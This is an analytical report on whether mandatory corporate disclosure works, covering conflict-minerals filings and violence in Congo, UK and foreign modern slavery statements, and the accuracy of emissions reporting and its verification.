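Chemical fingerprinting would be a better test of an ore's origin than a tag. Germany spent millions of dollars developing a version for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores, but nobody has used it to check where ore was mined. An expert told Global Witness that Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it, questioning its reliability. Even routine assays can hint at an ore's origin. Exporters usually have coltan tested for its metal content before they ship it, and Global Witness saw one sample that contained over 41 per cent tantalum, far above the usual grade of Rwandan ore.

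Global Witness could not have connected the mines to the brands without the companies' own disclosures. Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Sony and Toyota all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness linked to Rubaya. But companies can easily stop naming their smelters. Apple reported one of the four smelters, Ulba in Kazakhstan, in its supply chain for 2023, then stopped listing smelters in its 2024 report to the SEC. It told Global Witness that it had instructed suppliers to have their smelters stop buying the four metals from Congo and Rwanda, but it did not explain why it had dropped the list. The instruction may well be the more important change, but outsiders now have less information to check it against.

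### The effect on violence

Researchers have also studied whether the law reduced the fighting. GAO used monthly records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in eastern Congo from July 2004 to December 2022. It compared the territories the law was likely to affect most with those it was likely to affect less, before and after Congress passed it in July 2010. If violence had fallen further in the first group, the law would be a plausible reason. The model accounted for lasting differences between territories, events that affected the whole region in a given month, mineral prices, rainfall and fighting nearby.

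GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen, and found that it had spread in the most affected territories with small-scale gold mines. In the average such territory, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43 to 95 per cent higher than before the law. GAO found no similar spread around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines. A separate analysis compared each of eight neighbouring countries with an artificial "twin" built from data on other countries, and found that the law had probably made no difference there.

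The SEC disagreed with some of these findings and raised concerns about parts of the method. GAO made adjustments and reported that they did not materially change the results. In September 2010, two months after the law passed, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for about six months. GAO, like earlier researchers, counted the territories in those provinces among the most affected by the American law, so some of what it attributes to the law may be the effect of the ban.

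Academic studies that GAO summarises point in a similar direction. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim (2017) found more looting of civilians and more violence against them in the period before 2013. They suggest that armed groups pushed away from their usual mines turned to robbery to replace the lost income. Jeffrey Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016. He also found evidence that tantalum, tin and tungsten mines had 42 to 51 per cent fewer workers, and argues that unemployed miners had more reason to join a militia. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt (2018) found more battles, looting and attacks on civilians in territories with an average number of gold mines.

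Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) provide the most favourable evidence. They began their comparison in 2014, when companies started filing, rather than when the law passed. From then on, the probability of conflict fell in territories with an average number of small tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, but rose in those with an average number of gold mines.

The difference in starting dates may explain much of the disagreement. Parker and Vadheim's study period ended before any company had filed a report, so the harm they found came from the expectation of reporting, from buyers who left the region, and probably from the mining ban, rather than from anything in the reports. Baik and colleagues measured what happened once tracing schemes and annual filings were running. The law may well have done damage at first and later made some mines safer.

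Every study that looked at gold found problems. Most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, beyond the SEC's reach. Gold is also the hardest of the four metals to trace, because it is easily separated from the surrounding rock, which can help identify the mine for the other three. Armed groups that wanted income therefore had reason to move to gold. In a survey of 829 mines between 2021 and 2023, the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian research institute, found armed groups, army units or armed criminal networks interfering at 55 per cent of small gold mines and 35 per cent of the others.

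That gap is not evidence of a lasting improvement for tantalum, because GAO's data on violence stop in 2022, before M23 captured Rubaya and began to tax its coltan. In a 2020 study of mining communities, households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining officials, but they did not report feeling any safer.

An accurate report might not have changed this. GAO argued in its concluding observations, quoted by the law firm blog Cooley PubCo, that the conflict would persist even if the rule had cut off all mineral revenue, because of corruption, ethnic tension, poverty and rivalry between Congo and its neighbours. Armed groups also get money from other sources, such as roadblocks, kidnapping and taxes on crops.

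### The campaign to end the rule

French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, conflate several of these questions in their June 2026 letter to President Trump. They cite an estimate that companies had spent $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, and argue that the filings still do not show whether minerals finance armed groups. They also cite GAO's finding on violence and Parker and Vadheim's on looting. In their view, the rule has driven American companies out of Central Africa and left its minerals to China. They quote a Rwandan minister who told Congress in 2015 that the result was an "Africa-free" market instead of a "conflict-free" one.

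The letter does not mention that the audit lapsed in 2014 or that the SEC's staff stopped recommending enforcement of the due-diligence requirement in 2017. Some of its evidence of failure therefore comes from a regime that the government had already stopped checking. This is not enough to defend the rule, since an audit of a company's procedures would not have revealed where the metal came from, and the harm before 2014 happened while the audit requirement was still in place. But it does weaken the inference that companies cannot produce reliable information, because hardly anyone has required them to.

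Hill and Huizenga ask the president to use one of two powers. He can end the requirement, but only if armed groups are no longer directly involved in the mineral trade and benefiting from it. That would be hard to establish while M23 collects taxes at Rubaya, whatever the peace agreement between Congo and Rwanda provides. He can also revise or waive the requirement on national security grounds, for which he need only determine that the change is in the national interest. Global Witness instead asks the United States to strengthen and enforce section 1502. Hill and Huizenga's letter has no legal force, so the duty to file remains unless the president or Congress acts.

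## Publishing a statement of steps taken: modern slavery

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large companies to publish a statement each year of the steps they took to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their business and supply chains. A company that took no steps can comply by saying so, whereas a company that files on conflict minerals has to ask its suppliers some questions. The government hoped for a "race to the top", in which consumers, investors and campaigners would read the statements and press companies to do more, according to the Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026), an assessment of its plans to reform the duty.

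### What a company has to publish

The duty applies to companies and partnerships that do business in the UK, supply goods or services and have a turnover of at least £36 million. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the threshold is measured against the whole group's worldwide turnover, and that it doesn't matter where the company was formed. The Home Office estimates that about 22,000 organisations have to publish.

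A chain of garden centres with a turnover of £50 million might sell paving stone from Indian quarries and hire seasonal staff through an agency. Its board must approve its modern slavery statement, a director must sign it, and the company must link to it from its homepage. The act lists topics that the statement "may" include, such as policies, checks on suppliers and staff training. But Benson, Good and colleagues explain in *Proposed Amendments to the UK Modern Slavery Act* that companies keep discretion over the content. The chain could describe a training session for its office staff without mentioning the quarries or the agency.

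Companies can report that they took "no steps" because Parliament chose to impose a disclosure duty. If a company had to take steps before it could publish a lawful statement, section 54 would be a conduct rule, and someone would have to decide which steps were enough. Critics regard the option as permission to do nothing. An independent review recommended deleting it in 2019, and Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights repeated the recommendation in 2025, according to LexBlog (2025). Deleting it would probably achieve little by itself, since the garden-centre chain could comply by holding one training session. It might even make the statements less informative, because "we took no steps" is one of the few unambiguous statements a company can make under section 54.

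The only sanction for publishing nothing is a court order, and the law firm Travers Smith confirmed in 2026 that no Home Secretary had ever sought one. Even a successful case might achieve little, because the company could comply by publishing one sentence saying that it had taken no steps.

### How many companies comply

The Home Office commissioned the independent review in July 2018. The review's interim report on supply chains, summarised in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, estimated that over a third of eligible firms were not complying. Businesses and campaigners who gave evidence largely agreed that this was because nobody enforced the duty and companies found it confusing.

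The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit organisation that tracks companies' human rights records, ran the only public collection of statements in the act's first five years. In February 2021 it published its assessment of more than 16,000 of them, *UK Modern Slavery Act*, which put non-compliance at 40 per cent of companies.

The two figures are close, but neither is based on a complete list of the companies the duty covers. The review recommended that the government draw up such a list. In June 2026 the Home Office still described the level of non-compliance as unknown.

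### What the statements contain

The Resource Centre found that many companies had published general statements that did not address the risks in their own sectors and regions, which it blamed on the lack of compulsory topics. *Strengthening Transparency in Supply Chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill*, published by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) after ten years of the duty, similarly concludes that research has shown little impact on corporate transparency, because companies mostly publish poor statements or none.

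In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, reported on a sample of 100 large listed companies. It worked with Lancaster University and the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, an official who promotes good practice against slavery. About one in ten of the companies had published no modern slavery statement, and only about a third of the statements were clear and easy to read.

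All of these studies judge the statements by what companies chose to discuss, so they can't show whether a statement is true or how carefully a company inspects its suppliers. Testing accuracy requires evidence from the workplace, which usually comes from police or journalists. In September 2024 the BBC reported that a gang had forced 16 people to work at a McDonald's restaurant in Cambridgeshire or at a factory that made pitta bread for several supermarket chains. Four of the men had their wages paid into a single bank account, a well-known warning sign. The exploitation lasted more than four years and ended in 2019, after victims contacted the police in the Czech Republic. By then, section 54 had for about three years required companies as large as McDonald's and the supermarkets to publish statements.

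### Whether the duty changed anything

CCLA, a fund manager that grades the largest British listed companies on modern slavery, has found that a minority disclose cases in their operations or supply chains. But their statements seldom make clear whether they went looking because of section 54, a customer's question or a newspaper story. It is hard to find a documented case of a company that discovered a victim and put things right because it had to publish a statement.

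The Resource Centre concluded that the act had not driven significant improvement in corporate practice. This is probably right, but much of its evidence consists of the statements themselves, which are a poor guide to practice. A company that improved its checks but kept publishing the same uninformative statement would appear to have done nothing.

Defenders of the duty argue that it works inside the company. A director who has to sign a statement may ask, perhaps for the first time, where the company's labour agency finds its workers. Travers Smith believes the act made managers pay attention to risks that had not been a high priority. In a 2016 survey of large companies by Hult International Business School and the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities, respondents reported that twice as many senior executives were actively involved in the issue as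 before the act. If the duty works this way, it can work even when statements are inaccurate or nobody outside the company reads them.

The survey is weak evidence, however. Companies described their own behaviour, those that took part were probably more interested in the subject than most, and an executive's involvement does not necessarily change conditions in a factory. Travers Smith also thinks that for many organisations reporting has been more about compliance than managing risk. The law firm CMS, in *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*, attributes compliance mainly to environmental and social commitments, scrutiny by stakeholders and buyers' procurement requirements. A garden-centre chain that nobody scrutinises faces little of this pressure. The evidence is consistent with a modest rise in attention in the early years, mostly among companies that already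 had a reputation to protect.

### What California, Australia and Canada added

Three other laws require a similar statement, and each includes something that section 54 lacks.

| Law | Compulsory topics | Public register | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2010 | Five | No | Court order to comply |
| UK, 2015 | None | Voluntary, since 2021 | Court order to comply |
| Australia, 2018 | Seven | Yes | None, but the minister can name the company |
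| Canada, 2023 | Seven | Yes | Fine of up to C$250,000, including for false statements |

The laws also differ in their thresholds, their dates and the companies they cover, so the comparison can't cleanly isolate the effect of compulsory topics or fines. Still, if either were enough to make statements informative, the comparison should show some sign of it.

California's act covers retailers and manufacturers with worldwide receipts above $100 million. They must disclose to what extent, if any, they assess risks in their supply chains, audit suppliers, require suppliers to certify their materials, hold staff to account and train them. They must also say whether their audits were independent and unannounced. The state's tax authority gives the attorney general a list of the companies covered, the kind of list the British review recommended. The attorney general can use it to find companies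 that haven't published, but the public cannot.

The five topics do make omissions easier to spot. Rachel Birkey and colleagues (2018), in *Mandated Social Disclosure*, studied 105 retailers and found fairly high compliance, but judged the disclosures more symbolic than substantive. They also found that the retailers' share prices fell when the act passed, especially for larger companies and those with riskier supply chains. Investors evidently expected the duty to cost companies money, but we can't tell from the share prices whether they expected better conduct, lawsuits or just paperwork.

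The act relies on consumers being able to use what companies publish. Adam Chilton and Galit Sarfaty tested this with survey experiments in *The Limitations of Supply Chain Disclosure Regimes* (2017). They showed American respondents disclosures of the kind that the Californian act produces, some from companies that did a lot to check their suppliers and some from companies that did little, and asked what they thought of the companies. Respondents had trouble telling the weak disclosures from the strong ones, and tended to give the weak ones too much credit.

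The result would probably be worse for the law in a shop, since survey respondents were asked to read the disclosure and few shoppers would look for it. If readers reward a weak statement almost as much as a strong one, a company that pays for thorough checks gains little from publishing them, and the race to the top does not start. The case for these laws rests mainly on investors and campaigners, who can read the statements more expertly than consumers.

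Australia's act gives those expert readers more information. It applies to organisations with annual revenue of at least A$100 million, which must describe, among other things, their supply chains, the risks of modern slavery in them, what they did about those risks and how they judge whether it worked. The government publishes the statements on a searchable register. There is no fine for failing to file.

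The Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal charity, and its partners used the register to run a more demanding test than any of the British ones. They chose companies that bought from industries with well-documented forced labour, such as Malaysian rubber gloves and Thai seafood, so they could check whether each company had mentioned a known risk. *Paper Promises?* (2022) examined 102 statements from the first round of reporting. It found that 77 per cent of the companies had left out something the act required, and 52 per cent had failed to identify an obvious risk. *Broken Promises* (2022) covered 92 companies in the second round and found that the figures were 66 and 43 per cent.

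The improvement may be genuine, or companies may have learned which risks readers expect to see. But the second report also compared the two years' statements and found that companies had failed to keep more than half of the promises they made in the first year. Fixed topics and a register made this check possible without access to factories. The check covers only what a company has admitted or promised, so a cautious company may promise less the next year.

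John McMillan, a former Commonwealth Ombudsman, completed the act's required three-year review in 2023. He found no hard evidence that the act had yet caused meaningful change for people living in modern slavery. He recommended penalties, including for knowingly false statements, and a duty to operate a due diligence system for finding and dealing with abuse. In 2026, Travers Smith reports, Australia announced a plan to go further with a conduct rule, which would make it a crime for large companies to fail to prevent modern slavery in their supply chains unless they had taken reasonable steps.

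Canada's act took effect in January 2024. An organisation that fails to report, or knowingly makes a false or misleading statement, can be fined up to C$250,000, and directors who authorised the offence can also be liable. Officials may enter business premises and examine documents to verify compliance. Britain's act provides neither this inspection power nor a penalty for false statements. Organisations filed more than 5,000 reports in the first round, and the minister's first report to Parliament recorded no charges. The fine may well have encouraged organisations to report, although a new law with a firm deadline and wide publicity might have done so without it. Officials have not yet used the fine to test the accuracy of any report. To prosecute a false statement, they would first have to discover that it was false, and the act does not require them to inspect anyone.

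### The bill now before the House of Lords

On 30 June 2026 the UK government introduced the Immigration and Asylum Bill, which would give section 54 most of the features of the other countries' laws. The Commons passed it by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November (EconoTimes, *UK Commons Passes Bill Extending Standard Migrant Settlement Wait to 10 Years*, 2026), and it was still in the House of Lords on 27 November (UK Parliament, *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, 2026). Most of the political argument is about asylum and settlement, and Travers Smith expects the reporting clauses to attract little attention and perhaps to pass unamended.

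Statements would have to cover six topics: the organisation's structure and supply chains, its risks, policies, due diligence, training and effectiveness. A company with nothing to report on a topic would have to say so and explain why. The garden-centre chain could no longer omit the quarries, but it could write that it had not assessed them because it lacked the staff. According to CMS, companies could still publish a "no steps" statement, although few could sensibly do so. The Home Office confirms that the bill sets no minimum level of action.

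The duty would extend to public authorities above a budget threshold that ministers will set later. The Home Office's estimates assume a threshold of £36 million, which would bring in about 380 groups of public bodies. Organisations would have to publish their statements within six months of the end of their financial year, and ministers could require them to upload them to a central registry. Whoever signs a statement would have to declare that it is accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief.

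Ministers could also fine an organisation that fails to comply without a reasonable excuse. The maximum is £1 million or 1 per cent of turnover, whichever is higher, and ministers can impose only one penalty for each year's statement. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum is £20 million. If this company saves £200,000 a year by not investigating its labour agencies, a fine deters it only when the size of the fine times the chance of paying it exceeds that saving. A £20 million fine therefore deters if the chance is above 1 per cent. Travers Smith expects early penalties to fall well below the maximum, and a £1 million fine would deter only if the chance were above 20 per cent.

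Officials could easily reach those odds for a missing statement if they had a full list of who must file. They could also reach them for a blank section, which is easy to spot. But if a company falsely says it interviews agency workers every year, someone has to ask the workers to find out, and the chance of that could easily be under 1 per cent. The bill is therefore likely to produce more and fuller statements, but not much more reliable ones. BIICL expects more organisations to publish but doubts that quality will improve significantly.

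The Home Office estimates that the reporting changes will have a continuing cost of £3.6 million over ten years, all of it for the time of the organisations that file and none for checking accuracy. Public bodies account for about £1.6 million, mostly for drafting their statements. Companies account for £2 million, based on an hour to upload the first statement and half an hour for each later one, which comes to about £18 per company in the first year. The Home Office also expects to spend money on monitoring compliance, investigating breaches and handling appeals, but it gives no figure. Its signs of success are more uploaded statements, penalties that lead companies to publish, statements that cover all six topics and the first reports from public bodies, all of which could improve even if the statements were untrue.

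The investigations might extend to whether a statement is true, depending on regulations that ministers have yet to write. Those regulations will also establish who enforces the regime. The signed declaration of accuracy offers some protection, but it covers only what the signatory knows or believes, so a director who asks few questions can sign it honestly. Travers Smith notes that the bill creates no personal offence for the signatory.

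The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body that advises the government on the evidence behind new rules, rated the Home Office's assessment "red", meaning not fit for purpose, mainly because the department had not shown why it rejected other options. According to EIN's *RPC gives 'red', 'not fit for purpose' rating for two measures*, the committee also found that the Home Office had not adequately explained its cost assumptions for the reporting changes. The rating is advisory and does not judge the policy itself.

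BIICL points out that the bill does not go as far as laws in the European Union and the United States, which between them require human rights due diligence and ban trade in goods made with forced labour. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, in the *Immigration and Asylum Bill Policy Brief* (2026), welcomes the reporting changes but wants the government to go further, warning that the UK is becoming a dumping ground for goods made with forced labour. The Home Office expects the bill to become law in 2027. Ministers will then choose when the reporting changes start, and Travers Smith warns that this could take months or years.

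## Reporting a number: emissions and pollution

Reports on conflict minerals and modern slavery consist mostly of prose, which gives companies room to be vague. A figure such as "40,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide" is more precise, and anyone can compare it with last year's figure or a competitor's. But most companies calculate their emissions instead of measuring them directly, and two engineers who follow the rules honestly can get very different totals for the same plant.

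### How a facility arrives at its figure

A power station can measure its emissions with an instrument in the chimney that continuously records the concentration of carbon dioxide and the flow of gas. Since the 1990s the US acid rain programme has required these monitors on most large fossil-fuel power plants. They are expensive, work only where the gas leaves through a chimney, and are subject to error. *Comparison of Two U.S. Power-Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions Data Sets* (Ackerman and Sundquist, 2008) compared two federal data sets, one based partly on chimney monitors and the other on the fuel each plant burned. The national totals differed by 3.5 per cent, but the figures for individual plants differed by 17 per cent on average.

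Most other facilities use a formula:

emissions = activity × emission factor

A company can estimate its emissions by multiplying an activity, such as the gas a factory burned or the hours a machine ran, by an emission factor, which is the average amount of pollution per unit of that activity. The formula works well for carbon dioxide from burning natural gas, because nearly all the carbon in the gas ends up as carbon dioxide. It works much worse for leaks, which depend on the age and condition of the equipment. The factor for a leaking valve is an average from valves tested earlier. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns in AP-42, its main compilation of air pollutant factors, that about half of all sources will emit more than the factor implies.

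Suppose a gas company has 1,000 pneumatic controllers, devices that use the pressure of the gas to open and close valves and release a little of it as they work. They run all year, or 8,760 hours. One set of tests suggests that a controller releases 0.03 kilograms of methane an hour. Another set, which included more worn and faulty devices, suggests 0.12 kilograms. Both factors are invented for illustration. The lower one gives 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.03 = 262,800 kilograms a year, or about 263 tonnes.

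The company then converts its methane figure into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. A tonne of methane warms the planet about 28 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over 100 years, and about 84 times as much over 20 years.

| Factor per controller | Methane | Carbon dioxide equivalent, 100 years | Carbon dioxide equivalent, 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 kg an hour | 263 tonnes | 7,400 tonnes | 22,100 tonnes |
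| 0.12 kg an hour | 1,051 tonnes | 29,400 tonnes | 88,300 tonnes |

The highest total is 12 times the lowest, although the company counted its controllers and hours correctly every time. The factor may determine whether the company has to report. US federal reporting generally starts at 25,000 tonnes, calculated over a 100-year time horizon, so a company with no other emissions would fall below the threshold with the lower factor and above it with the higher one. Regulators also use different time horizons, with 100 years in federal and Californian rules and 20 in New York's, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026).

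Where a regulator prescribes the factors, revising them can change a whole industry's figures at once. In 2024 the EPA revised Subpart W, its rule on how oil and gas companies calculate their methane emissions. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), an investigation by Rachel Santarsiero and Ashley Braun for the climate news site DeSmog, quotes one industry consultant who predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise by four to ten times, and another who expected an increase of about 16 per cent. The gas producer EQT cited the new rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. A reader who didn't know about the revision might conclude that EQT was polluting more.

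### Who checks the figure

| Scheme | Who checks the figure | Cost to the company of reporting another tonne |
|---|---|---|
| US Toxics Release Inventory | No outside verifier; the EPA queries some forms | None |
| US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | EPA software and staff check whether it is plausible | None |
| EU Emissions Trading System | An accredited verifier, every year | The price of an allowance |
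| Voluntary corporate reports | Whoever the company hires, if anyone | None |

The early "paper" reductions in factories' chemical releases appeared in the Toxics Release Inventory, an American register. A factory must use monitoring data if it already has them. Otherwise, it can make a reasonable estimate without taking new measurements. It must state how it arrived at each figure, for example by monitoring or with an emission factor, so readers can at least tell measurements from estimates.

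The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has stricter methods. It covers 47 categories of source. About 8,200 large emitters have to report (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). The EPA prescribes how each kind of facility calculates its emissions. Its software then looks for missing, inconsistent or unusual values, and staff ask the facility to explain or correct them. These checks catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a wrong number that looks normal. They also miss errors caused by a wrong prescribed factor, because every facility in the industry will report a similar error and none will stand out.

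In the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, a factory or power station must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. A national authority first approves its plan for monitoring emissions. An accredited verifier then examines its meters, fuel invoices and calculations each year and gives reasonable assurance, the more demanding kind. The verifier generally treats errors as material if they add up to 5 per cent or more for a plant that emits less than 500,000 tonnes a year, or 2 per cent or more for a larger plant.

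Because every tonne costs money, plants have a strong motive to under-report. If an allowance costs €70, a cement works that hides 20,000 tonnes a year saves €1.4 million. A plant that hands over too few allowances for its reported emissions pays a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still owes the allowances. But in *Nordzucker* (2015) the EU's Court of Justice held that this automatic fine does not apply when a plant covers its verified emissions in full and officials later discover that the report was too low. National governments set the penalty in those cases. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on the verifier, whom the plant chooses and pays. In an experiment in India, this arrangement distorted pollution audits.

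Power plants in China's carbon market calculated their emissions partly from the carbon content of their coal, and a plant that didn't have its coal tested had to use a high default value. A low laboratory result was therefore worth money. In March 2022 the environment ministry publicly accused four consulting and testing firms of falsifying data, including by tampering with coal samples. Having someone check the reports is not enough if the checker has no independent sample of the coal.

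Companies that report voluntarily mostly follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a private standard that divides emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources the company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys, and Scope 3 covers other emissions from its supply chain and the use of its products. Companies have a lot of freedom within these scopes. For example, a company that buys 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity from a grid that emits 0.35 tonnes per megawatt-hour has Scope 2 emissions of 35,000 tonnes. If it buys enough certificates from wind farms, it can report zero under the standard's alternative method. The standard requires companies to publish both results, but an advertisement may mention only the zero.

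Scope 3 emissions reporting has the largest gaps. *Harmonizing Corporate Carbon Footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) recalculated technology companies' emissions using one set of boundaries and found that the companies' own reports had left out about half the total. That estimate relies on models too, so it is better evidence of inconsistent reporting than of the true total.

### Comparing the figures with the air

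Pollution leaves evidence outside the company's records, so researchers have a better chance of testing the accuracy of a pollution report than of a modern slavery statement. Several groups have run such tests.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared trends in the air releases that factories reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with trends at the EPA's air monitors. When factories reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. They also checked the first digits of the numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many collections of natural measurements, in which about 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. Invented numbers often don't follow it. For lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, the monitor readings followed the pattern but the factories' reports did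 not.

The results suggest that the reports on those two chemicals were unreliable and that the published totals exaggerated some of the improvement, but neither test can identify a dishonest factory. Air monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants that don't have to report, and rounding or a widely shared formula can produce odd first digits.

Scientists can estimate a single facility's emissions by flying around it and comparing the air upwind and downwind. In *Measured Canadian Oil Sands CO2 Emissions Are Higher than Estimates Made Using Internationally Recommended Methods*, Liggio and colleagues (2019) used this method at surface mines in Canada's oil sands and found carbon dioxide emissions 13 to 123 per cent above those estimated from publicly available data. Companies are supposed to be able to calculate carbon dioxide emissions well. The aircraft estimates have some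 uncertainty because they scale up a few flights to a full year.

He and colleagues (2024) measured all the carbon-containing gases in the same region except carbon dioxide, carbon monoxide and methane. In *Total Organic Carbon Measurements Reveal Major Gaps in Petrochemical Emissions Reporting*, they estimated that the facilities released 20 to 64 times the amount industry had reported. Most of the difference came from heavier compounds that reporting had largely overlooked. A company could have completed its report correctly and still left out most of these emissions, because the form did not cover them.

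The largest comparison concerns methane from American oil and gas. *US Oil and Gas System Emissions from Nearly One Million Aerial Site Measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combined 15 aerial surveys of six regions that produced 52 per cent of the country's onshore oil and 29 per cent of its gas. The aircraft could detect only the larger plumes, so the researchers used simulations based on ground measurements to add the smaller leaks. They estimated that 2.95 per cent of the gas produced in these regions escaped, about three times the rate in the government's national inventory. The rate ranged from 0.75 per cent in one gas-producing region to 9.63 per cent in a fast-growing oil region.

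The main explanation is that facilities leak very unevenly. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2 per cent of well sites produced at least half of all well-site emissions. A tank hatch left open or a flare that has gone out can release more methane than hundreds of normal sites. Factors derived from tests of a few devices easily miss such events, so a company that applies those factors correctly will miss them too. The study is strong evidence that the calculation method gave too low a total. It does not establish which companies under-reported, because it tested the EPA's inventory, which draws partly on company reports.

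Newer work suggests that finding the biggest leaks is not enough. Williams and colleagues (2025, *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*) used measurements from more sensitive instruments to estimate how much methane American oil and gas facilities of every size released in 2021. They estimated a total of 14.6 million tonnes, 70 per cent of it from facilities that each emitted less than 100 kilograms an hour. Many aircraft and most satellites would miss a plume that small. An outside check by satellite can therefore expose a company with one enormous leak but give regulators little information about a company with thousands of small ones.

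Independent measurement also depends on somebody paying for it and acting on the results. In 2024 the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, launched MethaneSAT, a satellite for measuring emissions across whole oil and gas regions, but it lost contact with the ground in June 2025. The UN Environment Programme uses other satellites to spot large methane plumes and alerts the governments and companies responsible. Its report *An Eye on Methane* (2025) says that it had sent more than 3,500 alerts. The share receiving a response had risen from 1 to about 12 per cent in a year, so most alerts still went unanswered.

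Official testing can also fail if the company knows what the test looks like. American regulators tested Volkswagen's diesel cars in a laboratory, on a fixed driving cycle, and the cars passed. The cars' software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned up the pollution controls while it ran. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their report, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. After more than a year of questions, the EPA accused the company in September 2015 of installing the software. The regulators had a checker, a standard and penalties, but their test was predictable, which is also a worry with evaluations of AI models.

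### Whether the reported falls are real

Three well-known studies found that emissions fell by 7 or 8 per cent after companies had to publish them. The studies differ greatly in how much their evidence depends on the companies' own calculations.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that manufacturing facilities in the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent after the EPA published the data. Facilities had to calculate their emissions for 2010, but the public and their competitors first saw the figures in January 2012. Tomar found that the cut came once facilities could compare themselves with their peers, not from measurement alone, and that worry about future regulation appeared to be part of the motive.

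Tomar measures success using the same set of reports. The programme lets many facilities choose between a standard factor and laboratory tests of their own fuel. A plant that switches to tests because they give a lower number will appear to have cut its emissions. The timing doesn't rule this out, since a company embarrassed by its competitors' figures has a reason to change how it calculates its emissions as well as to reduce them. Prescribed methods do limit this, particularly for natural gas, whose carbon content varies little. Some of the 7.9 per cent reduction is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the reports.

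*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) had better data because it studied power plants, whose emissions the government had recorded before the programme began. Many of the larger plants also had chimney monitors. Plants covered by the programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7 per cent, and plants owned by listed companies cut theirs by more.

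They also found that companies with some plants inside the programme and some outside it moved emissions to the plants that did not have to report. If a company shifts a tenth of its generation from a reporting plant to an equally dirty plant below the threshold, its published total falls but its carbon dioxide emissions stay the same. The figures in the public database can therefore all be accurate and still give the wrong impression of the company's emissions. Anyone judging such a reporting duty needs data on the facilities it leaves out.

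The most believable fall in emissions after a reporting rule comes from Britain. From 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar et al., 2021) compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe and found that the UK companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent more, with no significant loss of gross margin. The study took its emissions data from the EU Emissions Trading System instead of the annual reports, so accredited verifiers had checked the figures for both groups under the same rules, before and after the change.

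This is good evidence that disclosure can affect conduct, but it is a weaker guide to duties that no one verifies. The British companies already had verified figures for their plants, and the new rule required them to show investors a company-wide total. A company with no verified figures might respond by adjusting its calculations instead of cutting emissions. Britain also introduced a minimum carbon price for power generators in 2013, and the effects of the two policies are hard to separate completely in the electricity sector. Because the EU caps total emissions across the system, allowances that British companies no longer needed could let plants elsewhere emit more. The companies probably did cut their emissions, but the benefit to the climate may have been smaller than the cut.

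### American rules at the end of 2026

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made many larger listed companies report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions if these were material to investors, and later obtain outside assurance. It never took effect. The commission suspended it in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, stopped defending it in March 2025 and on 29 May 2026 proposed to rescind it, according to Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026). The SEC now considers the rule bad policy and beyond its legal authority. The proposal would not replace the rule, leaving companies with the general duty to disclose what matters to investors, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *SEC’s Recission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026). Public comments closed on 3 August.

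The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said his agency should leave the EPA to do its own job, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Moves to Scrap Biden-Era Rule on Climate Risk Disclosures* (2026). But in September 2025 the EPA had proposed to end reporting for 46 of the 47 categories in its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. For most of the remaining category, oil and gas, it proposed in *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) to suspend reporting until 2034, when a federal methane charge is now due to begin.

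The EPA has not finished that rule and has kept postponing the deadline for reporting 2025 data. *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved it in February 2026 from March to 30 October. Environmental groups sued in April. On 8 October the EPA moved the deadline again, to 10 March 2027. The duty still exists, but no company has yet had to file for 2025.

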